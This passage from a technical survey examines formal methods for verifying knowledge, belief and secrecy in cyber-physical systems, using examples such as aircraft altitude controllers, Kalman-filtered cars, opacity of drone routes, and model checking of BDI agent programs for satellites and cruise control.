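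Even with the two-sided bound, the modeled pilot is more cautious than a real one, because the possible worlds contain every reading the altimeter could have given, while a real pilot sees only one. To model a single reading, an engineer can let the ordinary program choose a value for *reading* within the error bound and then run $L_a(alt_a := reading)$. All the possible worlds then agree about $alt_a$, so belief and possibility coincide and the belief operators are redundant.

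A controller that never descends can still be proved safe, so a verifier should also prove that each branch can run, for example with a formula of the form $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$.

### Whether the belief operators are necessary

Martins and colleagues acknowledge that plain differential dynamic logic can handle their example. An engineer can make $alt_a$ an ordinary variable, give it any value within the error bound, and let the controller test that value. The operator $[\alpha]$ covers every run, and so every possible reading. This fits Moses's argument about necessary conditions for actions, since the requirement concerns only behaviour and belief is part of how the controller meets it.

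They give two reasons for keeping the operators. The first is that the conversion fails for formulas with $\langle\alpha\rangle$. If the requirement is that the aircraft *can* get down to an altitude of 20, one run with a lucky reading is enough to satisfy it in the converted model, whereas belief should take all possible readings into account. The second reason is readability. In a controller with a second, gentler rate of descent, a condition on what the pilot considers possible turns into an inequality with $+\varepsilon$ where the original had $-\varepsilon$. An engineer could easily get the sign wrong, although the paper's own reversed inequality shows that belief operators do not prevent such mistakes.

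The liveness argument is the more convincing of the two, but the paper contains no worked liveness proof, and its example is very small. Martins and colleagues wrote the proof by hand and report no software for the extended logic, so KeYmaera X's record with trains and aircraft does not apply to it. Agents can have beliefs about the world but not about other agents' beliefs, so the logic cannot express the nested knowledge in the convoy example. Learned programs cannot contain differential equations or loops, so a pilot cannot imagine ten seconds of flight and update a belief accordingly in a single act of learning. The logic also has no degrees of belief, so a possible world with a one-in-a-billion reading prevents descent just as a likely one does.

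### Learning that one of two things happened

The learning operator does capture a distinction that is easy to lose in a program. Suppose a pilot feels the flaps move and knows that they went to either 10 or 20 degrees, but not which. The program is

$$L_a(flap_a := 10\ \cup\ flap_a := 20)$$

It leaves worlds of both kinds. The pilot believes that the setting is 10 or 20, but does not believe that it is 10 and does not believe that it is 20. Compare

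$$L_a(flap_a := 10)\ \cup\ L_a(flap_a := 20)$$

In the second program, the choice is outside the learning operator. The pilot learns that the setting is 10 in one run and 20 in another. The verifier does not know which run will occur, but the pilot ends each run with a definite belief. If the flap indicator is broken, an engineer who writes this program gives the pilot information that the cockpit does not provide.

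The distinction also affects the proof rules. To prove that a choice between two ordinary programs *can* lead to some result, the verifier only needs to find one branch that does. This shortcut is unsound for learning. Suppose a pilot either learns that the runway is clear or learns nothing, and cannot tell which. The first possibility alone would lead the pilot to believe that the runway is clear. But the pilot still considers the worlds left by the second possible, including any in which the runway is blocked, and so does not believe that it is clear. To prove a belief after a learned choice, the verifier has to prove it for both branches.

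### Approximate opacity

Secrecy has received more attention than belief in continuous systems, and researchers have mostly approached it through abstraction. *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yin and Zamani, 2019) notes that ordinary opacity is unreasonably strict for physical signals. It requires every secret run to have a matching non-secret run with *exactly* the same outputs, which assumes that an onlooker could distinguish two positions a nanometre apart. The paper instead allows the outputs to differ by up to $\delta$, the onlooker's measurement precision.

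Let $h(x)$ be the output in state $x$. A system is $\delta$-approximately initial-state opaque if, for every run $x_0, \dots, x_n$ that starts in a secret state, there is a run $x'_0, \dots, x'_n$ that starts in a non-secret state and satisfies

$$\max_i\ \lVert h(x_i) - h(x'_i)\rVert \le \delta$$

Suppose a drone launches from one of two pads, 8 metres apart, and flies the same route from either, shifted by 8 metres. The operator wants to conceal that a flight came from the hospital pad. An onlooker whose radar cannot separate positions within 10 metres of each other can never tell which pad the drone used, but one whose camera can separate positions 5 metres apart can tell immediately. The system is opaque exactly when the onlooker's resolution $\delta$ is at least 8 metres, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the operator estimates the onlooker's equipment.

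Yin and Zamani define similar properties for being in a secret state now (current-state opacity) and for having been in one at any particular moment (infinite-step opacity). A system can satisfy infinite-step opacity even if an onlooker knows that a drone visited a depot at either step 2 or step 3, as long as the onlooker never knows which. To check that the visit itself stays hidden, a verifier needs the formula $\Box\,\neg K_a\,\Diamond^- sec$ from the discussion of finite models.

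For finite systems, their algorithm tracks the set of states consistent with the outputs so far, much like a belief set. It must also track the actual state, because whether an output is within $\delta$ depends on the true output.

#### Transferring a verdict from the abstraction

The usual relation between a system and its abstraction guarantees only that the abstraction can imitate every real run, which is not enough for secrecy, as the river-road example showed. Yin and Zamani therefore require imitation in both directions. For initial-state opacity, with a maximum output error of $\varepsilon$, their relation has these conditions:

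- Every secret initial state of the real system has a related secret initial state in the abstraction.
- Every non-secret initial state of the abstraction has a related non-secret initial state in the real system.
- Related states have outputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other.
- From related states, each system can match every move of the other and end in related states again.

If the abstraction is $(\delta - 2\varepsilon)$-opaque, the real system is $\delta$-opaque. Any secret run of the real system is within $\varepsilon$ of a secret run of the abstraction. That run is within $\delta - 2\varepsilon$ of a non-secret run of the abstraction, which is within $\varepsilon$ of a non-secret run of the real system. The three distances add up to at most $\delta$.

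The abstraction can also be used to refute opacity. If the relation also holds in the opposite direction and the abstraction is *not* $(\delta + 2\varepsilon)$-opaque, the real system is not $\delta$-opaque. In the drone example, the two routes are between 7 and 9 metres apart in an abstraction with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. To prove secrecy against the 10-metre radar, the verifier shows that the abstraction passes the check with a tolerance of 9 metres. To refute secrecy against the 5-metre camera, the verifier shows that it fails the check with a tolerance of 6 metres. For an instrument with a precision of 8.5 metres, the tolerances are 7.5 metres for proving secrecy and 9.5 metres for refuting it. If the abstract routes are 8 metres apart, secrecy is neither proved nor refuted, and the engineer needs a finer grid.

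#### Building the grid

Yin and Zamani show how to construct such an abstraction for systems that are incrementally stable, meaning roughly that two copies with similar inputs move closer together wherever they start. Take a quantity that follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t$, with $x$ between −2 and 2 and inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, and suppose the onlooker measures $x$ itself. Let $\eta$ be the grid spacing for states and $\mu$ the spacing for inputs. Their condition becomes

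$$0.9\,\varepsilon + 10\mu + \eta \le \varepsilon$$

The dynamics shrink an existing error to 90% of its size, which leaves room for new rounding errors. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the spacings $\eta = 0.04$ and $\mu = 0.001$ are small enough, and the grid has 101 states.

The opacity check may have to consider every subset of those states, about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ in total, although most may never arise in practice. A second variable with the same spacing would raise the number of states to 10,201. The stability condition is also restrictive. If a vehicle's position accumulates its speed, two copies that start a metre apart stay a metre apart, and the condition fails for every grid. An engineer may be able to restore stability by including a controller that steers the vehicle back to a planned path.

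The 2019 paper illustrates the method on finite systems with a few states, and contains neither software nor a continuous case study. Later work extends the theory. *Compositional Synthesis of Opacity-Preserving Finite Abstractions for Interconnected Systems* (2020) and *Verification of Initial-State Opacity for Switched Systems* (2020) build the abstraction of a large system from abstractions of its components. *On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) adds probabilities. The survey *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) says that discretisation can still require significant computation, and that the field needs standard benchmarks to show how methods perform outside the worst case.

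### Certificates instead of grids

Some researchers now avoid discretisation by searching for a barrier certificate, a function on the continuous states that proves the system cannot reach a forbidden region from its starting states. To check knowledge, they apply it to two copies of the system at once. The forbidden region then consists of pairs of states in which the copies' outputs have stayed close but the facts differ, for example because only one copy has a fault.

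*Verification of Diagnosability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to check whether an observer always detects a fault within a finite time. If the check succeeds, the method can also construct the fault detector. The paper demonstrates the method on one case study.

In *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) handle secrecy and knowledge in one framework for systems with random disturbances. Their knowledge property, detectability, holds if an observer can locate the state to within a given distance with at least a given probability. The analysis uses two copies of the system. Random disturbances drive the first, while an adversary steers the second, trying to keep its outputs close to the first copy's but end in a state far from the first copy's state.

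Their only example has one variable, which follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + w_t$ for ten steps with random noise $w_t$. The observer sees $x^2$ to within 0.5 and must locate the final value of $x$ to within 0.8. If $x$ ends at 0, the observer can narrow it to between about −0.71 and 0.71, which is close enough. If $x$ ends at 0.1, the observer cannot rule out −0.71, which is 0.81 away. In simulation the observer succeeds only 8.1% of the time. The certificate guarantees a success rate of at least 4.09%, about half that.

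That guarantee is weaker than a proof. The certificate is a neural network trained on 100,000 pairs of trajectories, and Cui and colleagues checked its conditions on a grid of 50 points per dimension. They found no violations, but the conditions could fail between the points.

The theorem behind the method also appears to have a gap. The adversary must choose its trajectory step by step, without knowing future noise, whereas a real observer can judge the whole record after the run. Suppose two alternative histories fit the early outputs, and the last output will rule out one of them at random. One alternative always survives, so the observer never locates the state. But the adversary must commit to one history at the start, and if the last output rules that one out, the method counts the run as a success for the observer. The method can therefore overstate what an observer knows. This problem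 does not affect the published example, because the adversary can follow the mirror image, $-x$, until the last step. It does not affect secrecy results either, since an innocent counterpart chosen without knowing future noise is still valid.

### Hybrid interpreted systems

*A Framework to Reason about the Knowledge of Agents* (Mohammed and Elmogy, 2017) represents each agent as a hybrid automaton and combines the automata into a "hybrid interpreted system". Its logic has clocks, constraints on continuous variables, and general operators for individual and group knowledge. It can express, for example, that a controller knows a gate will close within 5 seconds of its command.

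The weak point is the definition of what agents can distinguish, which compares the automata's discrete modes and ignores sensor readings. In the level-crossing example, a train signals when it is 500 metres from the crossing and then slows down. The controller waits 5 seconds before ordering the gate to close, and the gate takes another 4.5 seconds. The train's equation of motion puts it about 105 metres away when the gate closes, and it reaches the crossing about 3 seconds later. A train with a clock could therefore know, over the last 105 metres, that the gate is closed. In the model, however, the train stays in the mode *near* from the signal to the crossing, so if it can distinguish situations only by its own mode, it never knows that the gate is closed, even one metre away.

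Mohammed and Elmogy built a prototype in Prolog, a logic programming language. They say it can verify the properties in their example, but they report no running times. The prototype stores each agent's knowledge as a list and appends whatever other agents share, rather than computing knowledge from the states the agent cannot tell apart. Its search for reachable states may also run forever, because reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata and therefore for their logic.

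## Handling noisy sensors with degrees of belief

An altitude controller that descends only when every possible reading allows it must guard even against errors that occur once in a billion readings. Degrees of belief let an engineer accept such errors at a stated risk. Kröger and Fränzle develop this idea for the car approaching a parked vehicle. As before, safety means the car never collides if the lane is blocked ($y_E \le y_O$), and liveness means it eventually passes if the lane is clear ($y_E > y_O$). The car knows every position except $y_O$, which it measures once per time unit.

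### Three models of one sensor

Kröger and Fränzle compare three hybrid automata for this car. In the last two, the car keeps a safety margin $\delta$ and drives only while its reading is below $y_E - \delta$.

| Automaton | Reading | If the lane is clear | If the lane is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | the true $y_O$ | passes | never collides |
| Demonic (worst case) | any value within $\varepsilon$ of $y_O$ | may wait forever if the gap is at most $\delta + \varepsilon$ | never collides if $\delta \ge \varepsilon$ |
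| Stochastic | $y_O$ plus fresh, normally distributed noise | eventually passes, with probability 1 | eventually collides, with probability 1 |

The nominal verdict is too optimistic because no real sensor returns the true value, and this car has no margin for error.

The worst-case model has the opposite fault. Suppose the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Such errors have no maximum, so the verifier has to choose a cut-off, say $\varepsilon = 1.5$, and a margin of the same size. The car is then safe, but the model allows the sensor to read 1.5 too high every time. With a gap of 3 or less, the car might never pass. Kröger and Fränzle's case analysis shows that the car does pass when the gap is wide enough, so their statement that liveness is "perfectly impossible to achieve" in this model is too strong.

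In the stochastic model, safety fails because mistakes accumulate. The car takes a new reading each time unit and acts on that reading alone. If the lane is blocked, a misleadingly low reading moves the car forward by one unit, and later readings can stop it but never move it back. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a margin of 1.55, one reading in a thousand is misleading when the obstacle just barely blocks the lane. A collision takes 74 such readings, so it happens after about 74,000 time units on average, and a wider margin would only delay it.

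That conclusion is correct for a car that keeps only its latest sensor reading, but it is too pessimistic about what engineers can build, because they routinely combine readings.

### Keeping the estimate in the state

A Bayesian hybrid automaton has a probability distribution as part of its state. For a stationary obstacle and normally distributed errors, the distribution is also normal, and two numbers describe it: the estimate $\hat y_O$ and its precision $\rho$, which is 1 divided by the variance. If a single measurement has precision $\rho_m$, a new reading $m$ changes them to

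$$\rho' = \rho + \rho_m, \qquad \hat y_O' = \frac{\rho\,\hat y_O + \rho_m\,m}{\rho'}$$

This is the Kalman filter for a stationary object. The new estimate is an average weighted by precision, so later readings move it less and less. The condition for driving, called a guard, now refers to the whole distribution:

$$P_{x \sim N(\hat y_O,\,1/\rho)}(y_E > x) \ge \theta$$

The car drives only while it assigns a probability of at least $\theta$ to the lane being clear.

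Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, the required confidence is 99.9%, and the car starts with a flat prior, meaning that every obstacle position is equally likely. After $n$ readings, the estimate has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. An estimated gap of 0.5 is then $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations wide, and the car's confidence is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above its mean.

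| Readings | Standard deviation of the estimate | Confidence that the lane is clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 97.7% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 99.87% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 99.92% |

So the car needs ten readings. With an estimated gap of 0.25 it would need 39, because halving the gap means the car needs about four times as many readings. In practice the estimate also changes as readings arrive, so the number needed varies from one approach to the next.

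Kröger and Fränzle simulated the stochastic automaton and its filtered version 3,000 times each, with a required confidence of 90%. When the lane was clear, the filtered car soon drove steadily and passed much earlier than the unfiltered car, which kept stopping and starting. When the lane was blocked, the filtered car almost always stopped permanently, and its probability of collision levelled off at a low value.

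The filter works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the obstacle blocks the lane by 0.1, but a misaligned sensor places it 0.6 too far to the side. The estimated gap settles at 0.5. After about ten readings, the car is 99.9% confident that the lane is clear when it is actually blocked, and further readings make it more confident. Redundant sensors do not help if they share a cause of failure, as the iced airspeed probes on Air France 447 did.

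### What happens when the car tests after every reading

The guard limits the risk of each decision to $1-\theta$, but the car makes a decision after every reading. If the lane is only just blocked, each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly succeeding. Over ten tests, the chance that at least one wrongly succeeds may be higher, but cannot exceed 1%. If the tests continue forever, this chance approaches 100%, because the error of a running average eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard deviation, which shrinks with each reading.

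The danger is much smaller if the obstacle clearly blocks the lane. With an overlap of 0.5, the chance that any test ever wrongly succeeds is below 3 in 100,000, because the estimate soon settles near the true value. One wrong test also moves this car by only one unit, whereas it would commit a car designed to overtake after a single successful test to the whole manoeuvre.

A Bayesian could reply that the guarantee still holds under repeated testing if obstacles occur with the frequencies in the car's prior. The lane is then blocked on at most 0.1% of the occasions when the guard first succeeds, however many times the car has tested. But this figure is an average over many obstacles and does not limit the risk from a particular one. It also requires a prior that matches real frequencies, which a flat prior over all positions cannot do.

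To limit the risk for every obstacle, an engineer can make the guard stricter with each test. If the $n$th test wrongly succeeds with probability at most $0.001/(n(n+1))$, the risks of infinitely many tests add up to at most 0.001. With an estimated gap of 0.5, the car then needs 22 readings instead of ten.

### Whether an ordinary variable is enough

The parked vehicle doesn't require a new kind of automaton. An engineer can add $\hat y_O$ and $\rho$ as ordinary real variables, write the guard as an inequality between them, and verify the same temporal requirements as before, as Kröger and Fränzle do themselves. This also works for moving objects with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, because the distribution remains normal.

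They argue that it fails in general when the observed object makes its own decisions. In their example, two ships without radio contact approach each other in a narrow channel with one passing place. On arrival, ship O turns left if its sideways position $y_O$ is negative and right otherwise. Ship E must go to the opposite side but can only estimate $y_O$. It turns if it is at least 80% confident about O's choice, and otherwise makes an emergency stop. If E's estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, it is 69% confident that O will turn right, so it stops. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 84% confident and would turn.

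After O has turned, the part of E's distribution below zero moves left at speed 1, and the part above zero moves right at the same speed. One time unit later, O cannot be between −1 and 1. Yet if the standard deviation was 1, the mean of E's estimate is about 0.88, inside that interval, so a mean and a precision no longer describe what E believes.

The full Bayesian hybrid automaton therefore has three parts:

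- The *observed automaton* represents ship O and its rules.
- The *estimate automaton* applies a copy of O's rules to E's distribution. It splits the distribution wherever O might decide differently, moves each piece according to O's resulting mode, and corrects each piece with the next reading.
- The *controller automaton* represents ship E, whose guards refer to the resulting mixture of pieces.

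The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Merging all pieces with the same mode shortens the list, but the merged distribution may have no concise description.

This argument rests on an example and does not prove impossibility. A normal distribution cut off at both ends takes only five numbers to describe, including its weight. A fixed number of such pieces would probably be enough for a ship that decides once, so ordinary variables could still work. If an agent keeps making decisions, the number of pieces may grow without limit. Approximation is another option. *Max-Entropy Moment Filtering for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) tracks a finite set of averages and reconstructs an approximate distribution from them. This makes the state finite again, but a verifier would have to bound the approximation error.

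Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns the model, not the requirement. "The ships never collide" is still a temporal property when the state contains a distribution. The ship example alone is a reason to use richer automata, but not an epistemic logic.

The method also assumes that E knows O's rules and that O is not observing E. If O's owner changes the rules, E may become confident of the wrong turn, much as robot B's reading of 7 stopped guaranteeing a free position when an engineer changed robot A's threshold. If O were also observing E, each ship's estimate would have to include the other's estimate. Kröger and Fränzle consider having the agents share their measurements, which would remove the need to estimate. They note, however, that cost and privacy may rule this out and that people cannot report everything they perceive.

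### Counting the states in which a pilot is stalling

Sometimes the requirement itself refers to a degree of belief. *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic* (Chen, Primiero and colleagues, 2016) adds such degrees to the branching-time logic of knowledge. An agent's degree of belief in $\varphi$ is the proportion of states where $\varphi$ is true among those the agent cannot distinguish from the actual state. For example, when the corridor robot that never halts reads 4, it might be at 3, 4 or 5. Two of these positions are in the goal, so its degree of belief that it is in the goal is 2/3. A degree of 1 is the same as knowledge.

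They use the logic to look for situations in which a pilot is unaware of a stall:

$$EF\,(actualStall \wedge B^{Pilot}_{<0.05}\,actualStall)$$

The formula is true if the aircraft can reach a state in which it is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in the stall is below 5%. Raimondi, one of the logic's four designers, calls the 5% limit arbitrary.

To test the formula, Chen and colleagues adapted a NASA simulation of Air France 447, dividing speed, altitude and other quantities into a few levels each and injecting sensor failures. The resulting model had about 160,000 reachable states. Their prototype tool, Mc-COGWED, took less than 8 seconds to find 25 states that met the condition. The degree of belief was below 1.5% in five of them, where the airspeed probes had frozen, the nose was up, and the speed was so low that the stall warning had stopped. Chen and colleagues suggest a visual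 indicator for this situation, which would give the pilot fewer possible states to consider. They did not intend the model as an accurate reconstruction of the accident.

The result shows where the cockpit gives the pilot too little information, but the percentages mean little because the logic counts states and ignores how likely they are. If a pilot cannot distinguish 20 states, and the aircraft is stalling in one of them, the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is 5%. If an engineer divides each of the other 19 states in two, for example by recording altitude more finely, the degree falls to 1/39, or 2.6%, although neither the aircraft nor the cockpit has changed. Chen and colleagues defend equal weights as a reasonable choice when the pilot does not know the failure rates.

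Like $K$, the logic cannot represent a pilot who ignores the evidence. The model assumes that a stall warning is never false, so a modelled pilot who hears one is certain of the stall, unlike the real crew. The five states correspond to the later phase of the accident, after the warning had stopped.

For systems with known failure rates, Chen and colleagues offer a version with probabilities. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each step and stays broken, and an agent cannot see its condition. Counting states gives a belief of 1/2 that it is broken, whatever the failure rate. But a memoryless agent does not know how many steps have passed, and after infinitely many steps the machine is certainly broken. The probabilistic version therefore gives later steps less weight, using a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the degree of belief becomes

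$$\frac{0.1\,\beta}{1 - 0.9\,\beta}$$

This is 47% for $\beta = 0.9$ and 91% for $\beta = 0.99$. The verifier has to choose $\beta$, so this version replaces one arbitrary weighting with another.

### Undecidability with perfect recall

In both versions, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model. But the agents must be memoryless, so the logic cannot directly represent a car that becomes more confident with each reading. To model such a car, an engineer would have to include a rounded estimate in its local state.

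If agents have perfect recall, the problem becomes undecidable even for very simple formulas. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, prove this for

$$EF\,(Pr_i(p) > c)$$

which means that agent $i$ could at some point assign a probability greater than $c$ to $p$. With "the lane is clear" for $p$ and 0.999 for $c$, the formula asks whether a car could ever become confident enough to pass. No algorithm can answer this for every finite model in which the states change at random and the agent observes them only partially.

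The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and change state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine accepts some word with a probability above a given threshold. Van der Meyden and Patra build a system that runs the machine on randomly generated letters, while the agent sees the letters but not the machine's state. After any sequence of letters, the agent's probability that the machine is in an accepting state equals the machine's probability of accepting that word. The agent's confidence can therefore exceed the threshold exactly when the machine accepts some word with a probability above it.

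Without probabilities, verifying agents with perfect recall takes a lot of computation but is decidable, because a finite model has finitely many belief sets. With probabilities, the same model has infinitely many possible distributions over its states, so an agent's beliefs may never repeat.

Giving agents only a clock and their current observation may not solve the problem. Deciding such formulas for every $c$ would solve the Skolem problem of determining whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever reaches zero. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote, that problem had been open since the 1930s. One practical solution is to limit how far into the future the formula can refer. For example, whether the car could become confident within 20 readings is decidable because a finite model has finitely many histories of that length. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in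 Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) presents a decidable logic with statements about what an agent probably knows and what probably holds after a specific action. Its main result concerns whether a formula is true in all models, not whether a given system satisfies it.

### Control methods that use beliefs

Control engineers usually instead design a controller that satisfies a requirement on its own estimate of the state. For example, *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) replaces a constraint on the state with the condition that the constraint holds with a given probability under the current estimate, much like the guard in the parked-car example. Temporal logics can also express such conditions. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic, whose formulas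 refer directly to probability distributions.

These methods differ in what they assume about future readings. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) assumes that each reading will equal its predicted value. A car that estimates a gap of 0.5 after one reading can then plan to pass after ten readings, because the estimate stays at 0.5 and becomes more precise. The plan does not account for readings that shift the estimate. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* instead treats unexpected readings as the moves of an opponent, whose strength depends on the current uncertainty.

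Its guarantee, like that of the parked car's guard, only bounds the probability of failure at each instant. The paper describes a bound for the whole trip as a stronger goal, but does not establish one. According to *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026), existing safety filters of this kind for normally distributed beliefs also enforce safety one instant at a time. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) comes closer to what a passenger would want, because it uses the Kalman estimate to address the probability of leaving the safe set over a fixed number of steps.

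### Verification support in 2026

When two numbers describe the estimate, an engineer can use existing methods for stochastic hybrid automata. In 2022, Kröger and Fränzle knew of no tool or suitable data structures for the full Bayesian version, and no dedicated tool seems to have appeared since. Existing methods compute distributions over a system's states, but in the full Bayesian version each state contains distributions, so a tool would need to handle distributions over distributions.

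They propose statistical model checking, which simulates many runs and estimates how often the requirement fails. The simulator can represent each position estimate by a large set of sample positions, called particles, which also works for nonlinear motion. But every simulated run needs its own particles, and ruling out rare failures takes many runs. About 3,000 runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the probability of a collision is below 0.1%. A limit of one in a million requires about 3 million such runs.

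For finite models, Mc-COGWED checks the state-counting logic. The version of the logic with probabilities needs separate software for matrix calculations, which took about 26 minutes on a chain of 10,000 states. MCK can check the probability of simple facts, but only over a limited number of future steps. The code for *Estimation-Aware Reachability* is public, but its solver approximates the set of safe states with a neural network, so its output is not a proof.

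## Checking the program that makes the decisions

A car's software rarely stores every situation consistent with its sensor readings. It is more likely to store an entry such as "lane clear" and act on it whether or not it is true. In *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) check how a program acts on such entries. They separate high-level decisions from continuous control, write the decision-making program in a language with explicit beliefs and goals, and model check it. They argue that a verifier can guarantee that a machine never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, but not what the machine will bring about in the real world.

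### From sensor readings to stored beliefs

Their satellite controller has four parts:

- The *physical engine* runs the feedback control that fires the thrusters.
- The *continuous engine* does numerical work, such as calculating a route to a new position.
- The *abstraction engine* turns streams of numbers into discrete beliefs, and turns decisions into commands.
- The *reasoning engine* makes the decisions.

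When the fuel pressure at a thruster's output falls below 1, the abstraction engine adds the belief that the thruster is broken. The reasoning engine never receives the pressure itself. If the thruster is still using its first fuel line, the reasoning engine orders a switch to the second, and otherwise it aborts the manoeuvre.

The reasoning engine is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program. Its beliefs are its stored information, its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Dennis and colleagues use a BDI language called Gwendolen, whose plans have a trigger, a guard and a body. In their cruise-control program, the goal of driving at the speed limit triggers a plan whose guard requires the belief that the car can accelerate. The body tells the car to accelerate and then wait before checking its speed.

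Modeling all this as one hybrid automaton would turn complicated decisions into long sequences of modes, and tools for hybrid automata handle large numbers of modes poorly.

### Formulas about beliefs, goals and actions

The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), adds operators to linear temporal logic that refer to the program's own data:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| $B_a f$ | $f$ is among agent $a$'s stored beliefs or follows from them by the program's rules |
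| $G_a f$ | $a$ has the goal $f$ |
| $I_a f$ | $a$ has the goal $f$ and has selected a plan for it |
| $A_a f$ | the last action to change the environment was $f$, by $a$ |
| $P(f)$ | $f$ is true in the program's environment, such as a simulator |

A verifier can then require that whenever the agent believes $\varphi$ and has goal $\gamma$, it eventually does $\alpha$:

$$\Box\big((B_a\,\varphi \wedge G_a\,\gamma) \rightarrow \Diamond A_a\,\alpha\big)$$

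In the parked-vehicle example, $\varphi$ could be "the lane is clear", $\gamma$ could be "get past the obstacle" and $\alpha$ could be "drive on". Each operator applies to a single fact, so the language cannot express one agent's beliefs about another's.

Unlike $K_a\varphi$, $B_a\varphi$ can hold when $\varphi$ is false, because AJPF evaluates it by checking the program's memory, which may be wrong. The rescue robot in one of the case studies records a new position without consulting any sensor. If its wheels slipped, it would believe it was in a square it never reached. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this would be dangerous in practice. Stored beliefs do avoid the problem of logical omniscience, because a program that never factors a number has no belief about its prime factors.

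Dennis and colleagues summarise their method as replacing $\Box\neg bad$ with $\Box B_a \neg bad$, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". That reading actually corresponds to $\Box\neg B_a\,bad$, and a program that records nothing at all would satisfy it. The requirements in their case studies are more useful because they link actions to beliefs. For cruise control, they check

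$$\Box(A_{car}\,accelerate \rightarrow B_{car}\,safe)$$

Checking the program can show that the car accelerates only when it believes it is safe. If a separate analysis of the sensors shows that the car holds this belief only when it is true, the two results together prove that the car accelerates only when it is safe. The program check cannot replace the sensor analysis. It also ignores where a belief came from, so it cannot distinguish a belief based on acceptable evidence from one based on a forbidden source.

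### Trying every combination of beliefs

AJPF runs the actual program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to earlier points and try alternatives. To prepare a check, the verifier reads the abstraction engine's code and lists every belief the engine could add. A random choice among these beliefs then replaces the sensors, the abstraction engine and the outside world, and AJPF explores every possible choice. In the cruise-control study, these choices include reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor could produce.

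The extra combinations may cause false alarms, but they cannot make a faulty program pass. What a program has stored on one trace, unlike what it knows, does not depend on which other traces the model contains, so these formulas are ordinary trace properties. The model must still include everything that can really happen. Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous and change the incoming beliefs only when the program acts, so the check does not cover a report that arrives halfway through a decision.

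Some conclusions require assumptions about the world, which the method states as explicit formulas. AJPF showed that if the rescue robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square of its grid. To prove that the robot finds the human, Dennis and colleagues had to add three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the human exactly when they are in the same square.
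- Its beliefs about its own position are correct.
- The human does not move.

An automatic theorem prover then derived the conclusion for a 3-by-3 grid. Other methods must establish whether the assumptions are true, or a monitor can check for violations during operation.

### Results for a rescue robot, satellites and cruise control

| Program | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue robot, 3 by 3 grid | believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
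| Rescue robot, 6 by 6 grid | the same | 187 | 14 min |
| Satellite, no thruster faults | eventually believes it is holding its position, if planning and flight succeed | 33 | 12 s |
| Satellite, any thruster may fail | the same, unless it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| Leader of four satellites | after a square formation, eventually believes they are in a line, if all respond | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |
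| Cruise control, one lane | accelerates only if it believes this is safe | 7,127 | 7 min |
| Cruise control, several lanes | changes lane only if it believes this is safe | 8,366 | 23 min |

The satellite program provides the best evidence that the method is useful. Its developers had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware failures, and on physical satellite simulators in a laboratory. Model checking still revealed situations the program did not handle properly. For example, a thruster could be reported broken after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster could be reported broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. Dennis and colleagues report no faults in the other two programs.

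The cruise-control study builds on an earlier proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera, that cars obeying certain rules never collide. The new program adds goals and the lane rules of the British Highway Code. The check is supposed to show that the program still obeys the rules in the proof, but it shows this only in part. The proof also requires a moving car to brake whenever it is too close to the one ahead. The new program has a plan for braking, but the published property covers only acceleration.

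The checks are slow. The satellite check with thruster failures explored fewer than four states per second. AJPF has to execute real code to produce each new state, and the rescue robot's code also spends a lot of time computing which squares are still unchecked. To check a stronger property, that the satellite repairs its thruster and still reaches its position, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that only one of the three thrusters could fail.

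### Vehicle platooning

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) presents a Gwendolen program that makes the decisions about joining and leaving. A vehicle asks the leader for permission to join, and the vehicle that will be behind it opens a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader agrees, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand. The vehicle then switches to automatic speed control, and to automatic steering when it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle ahead.

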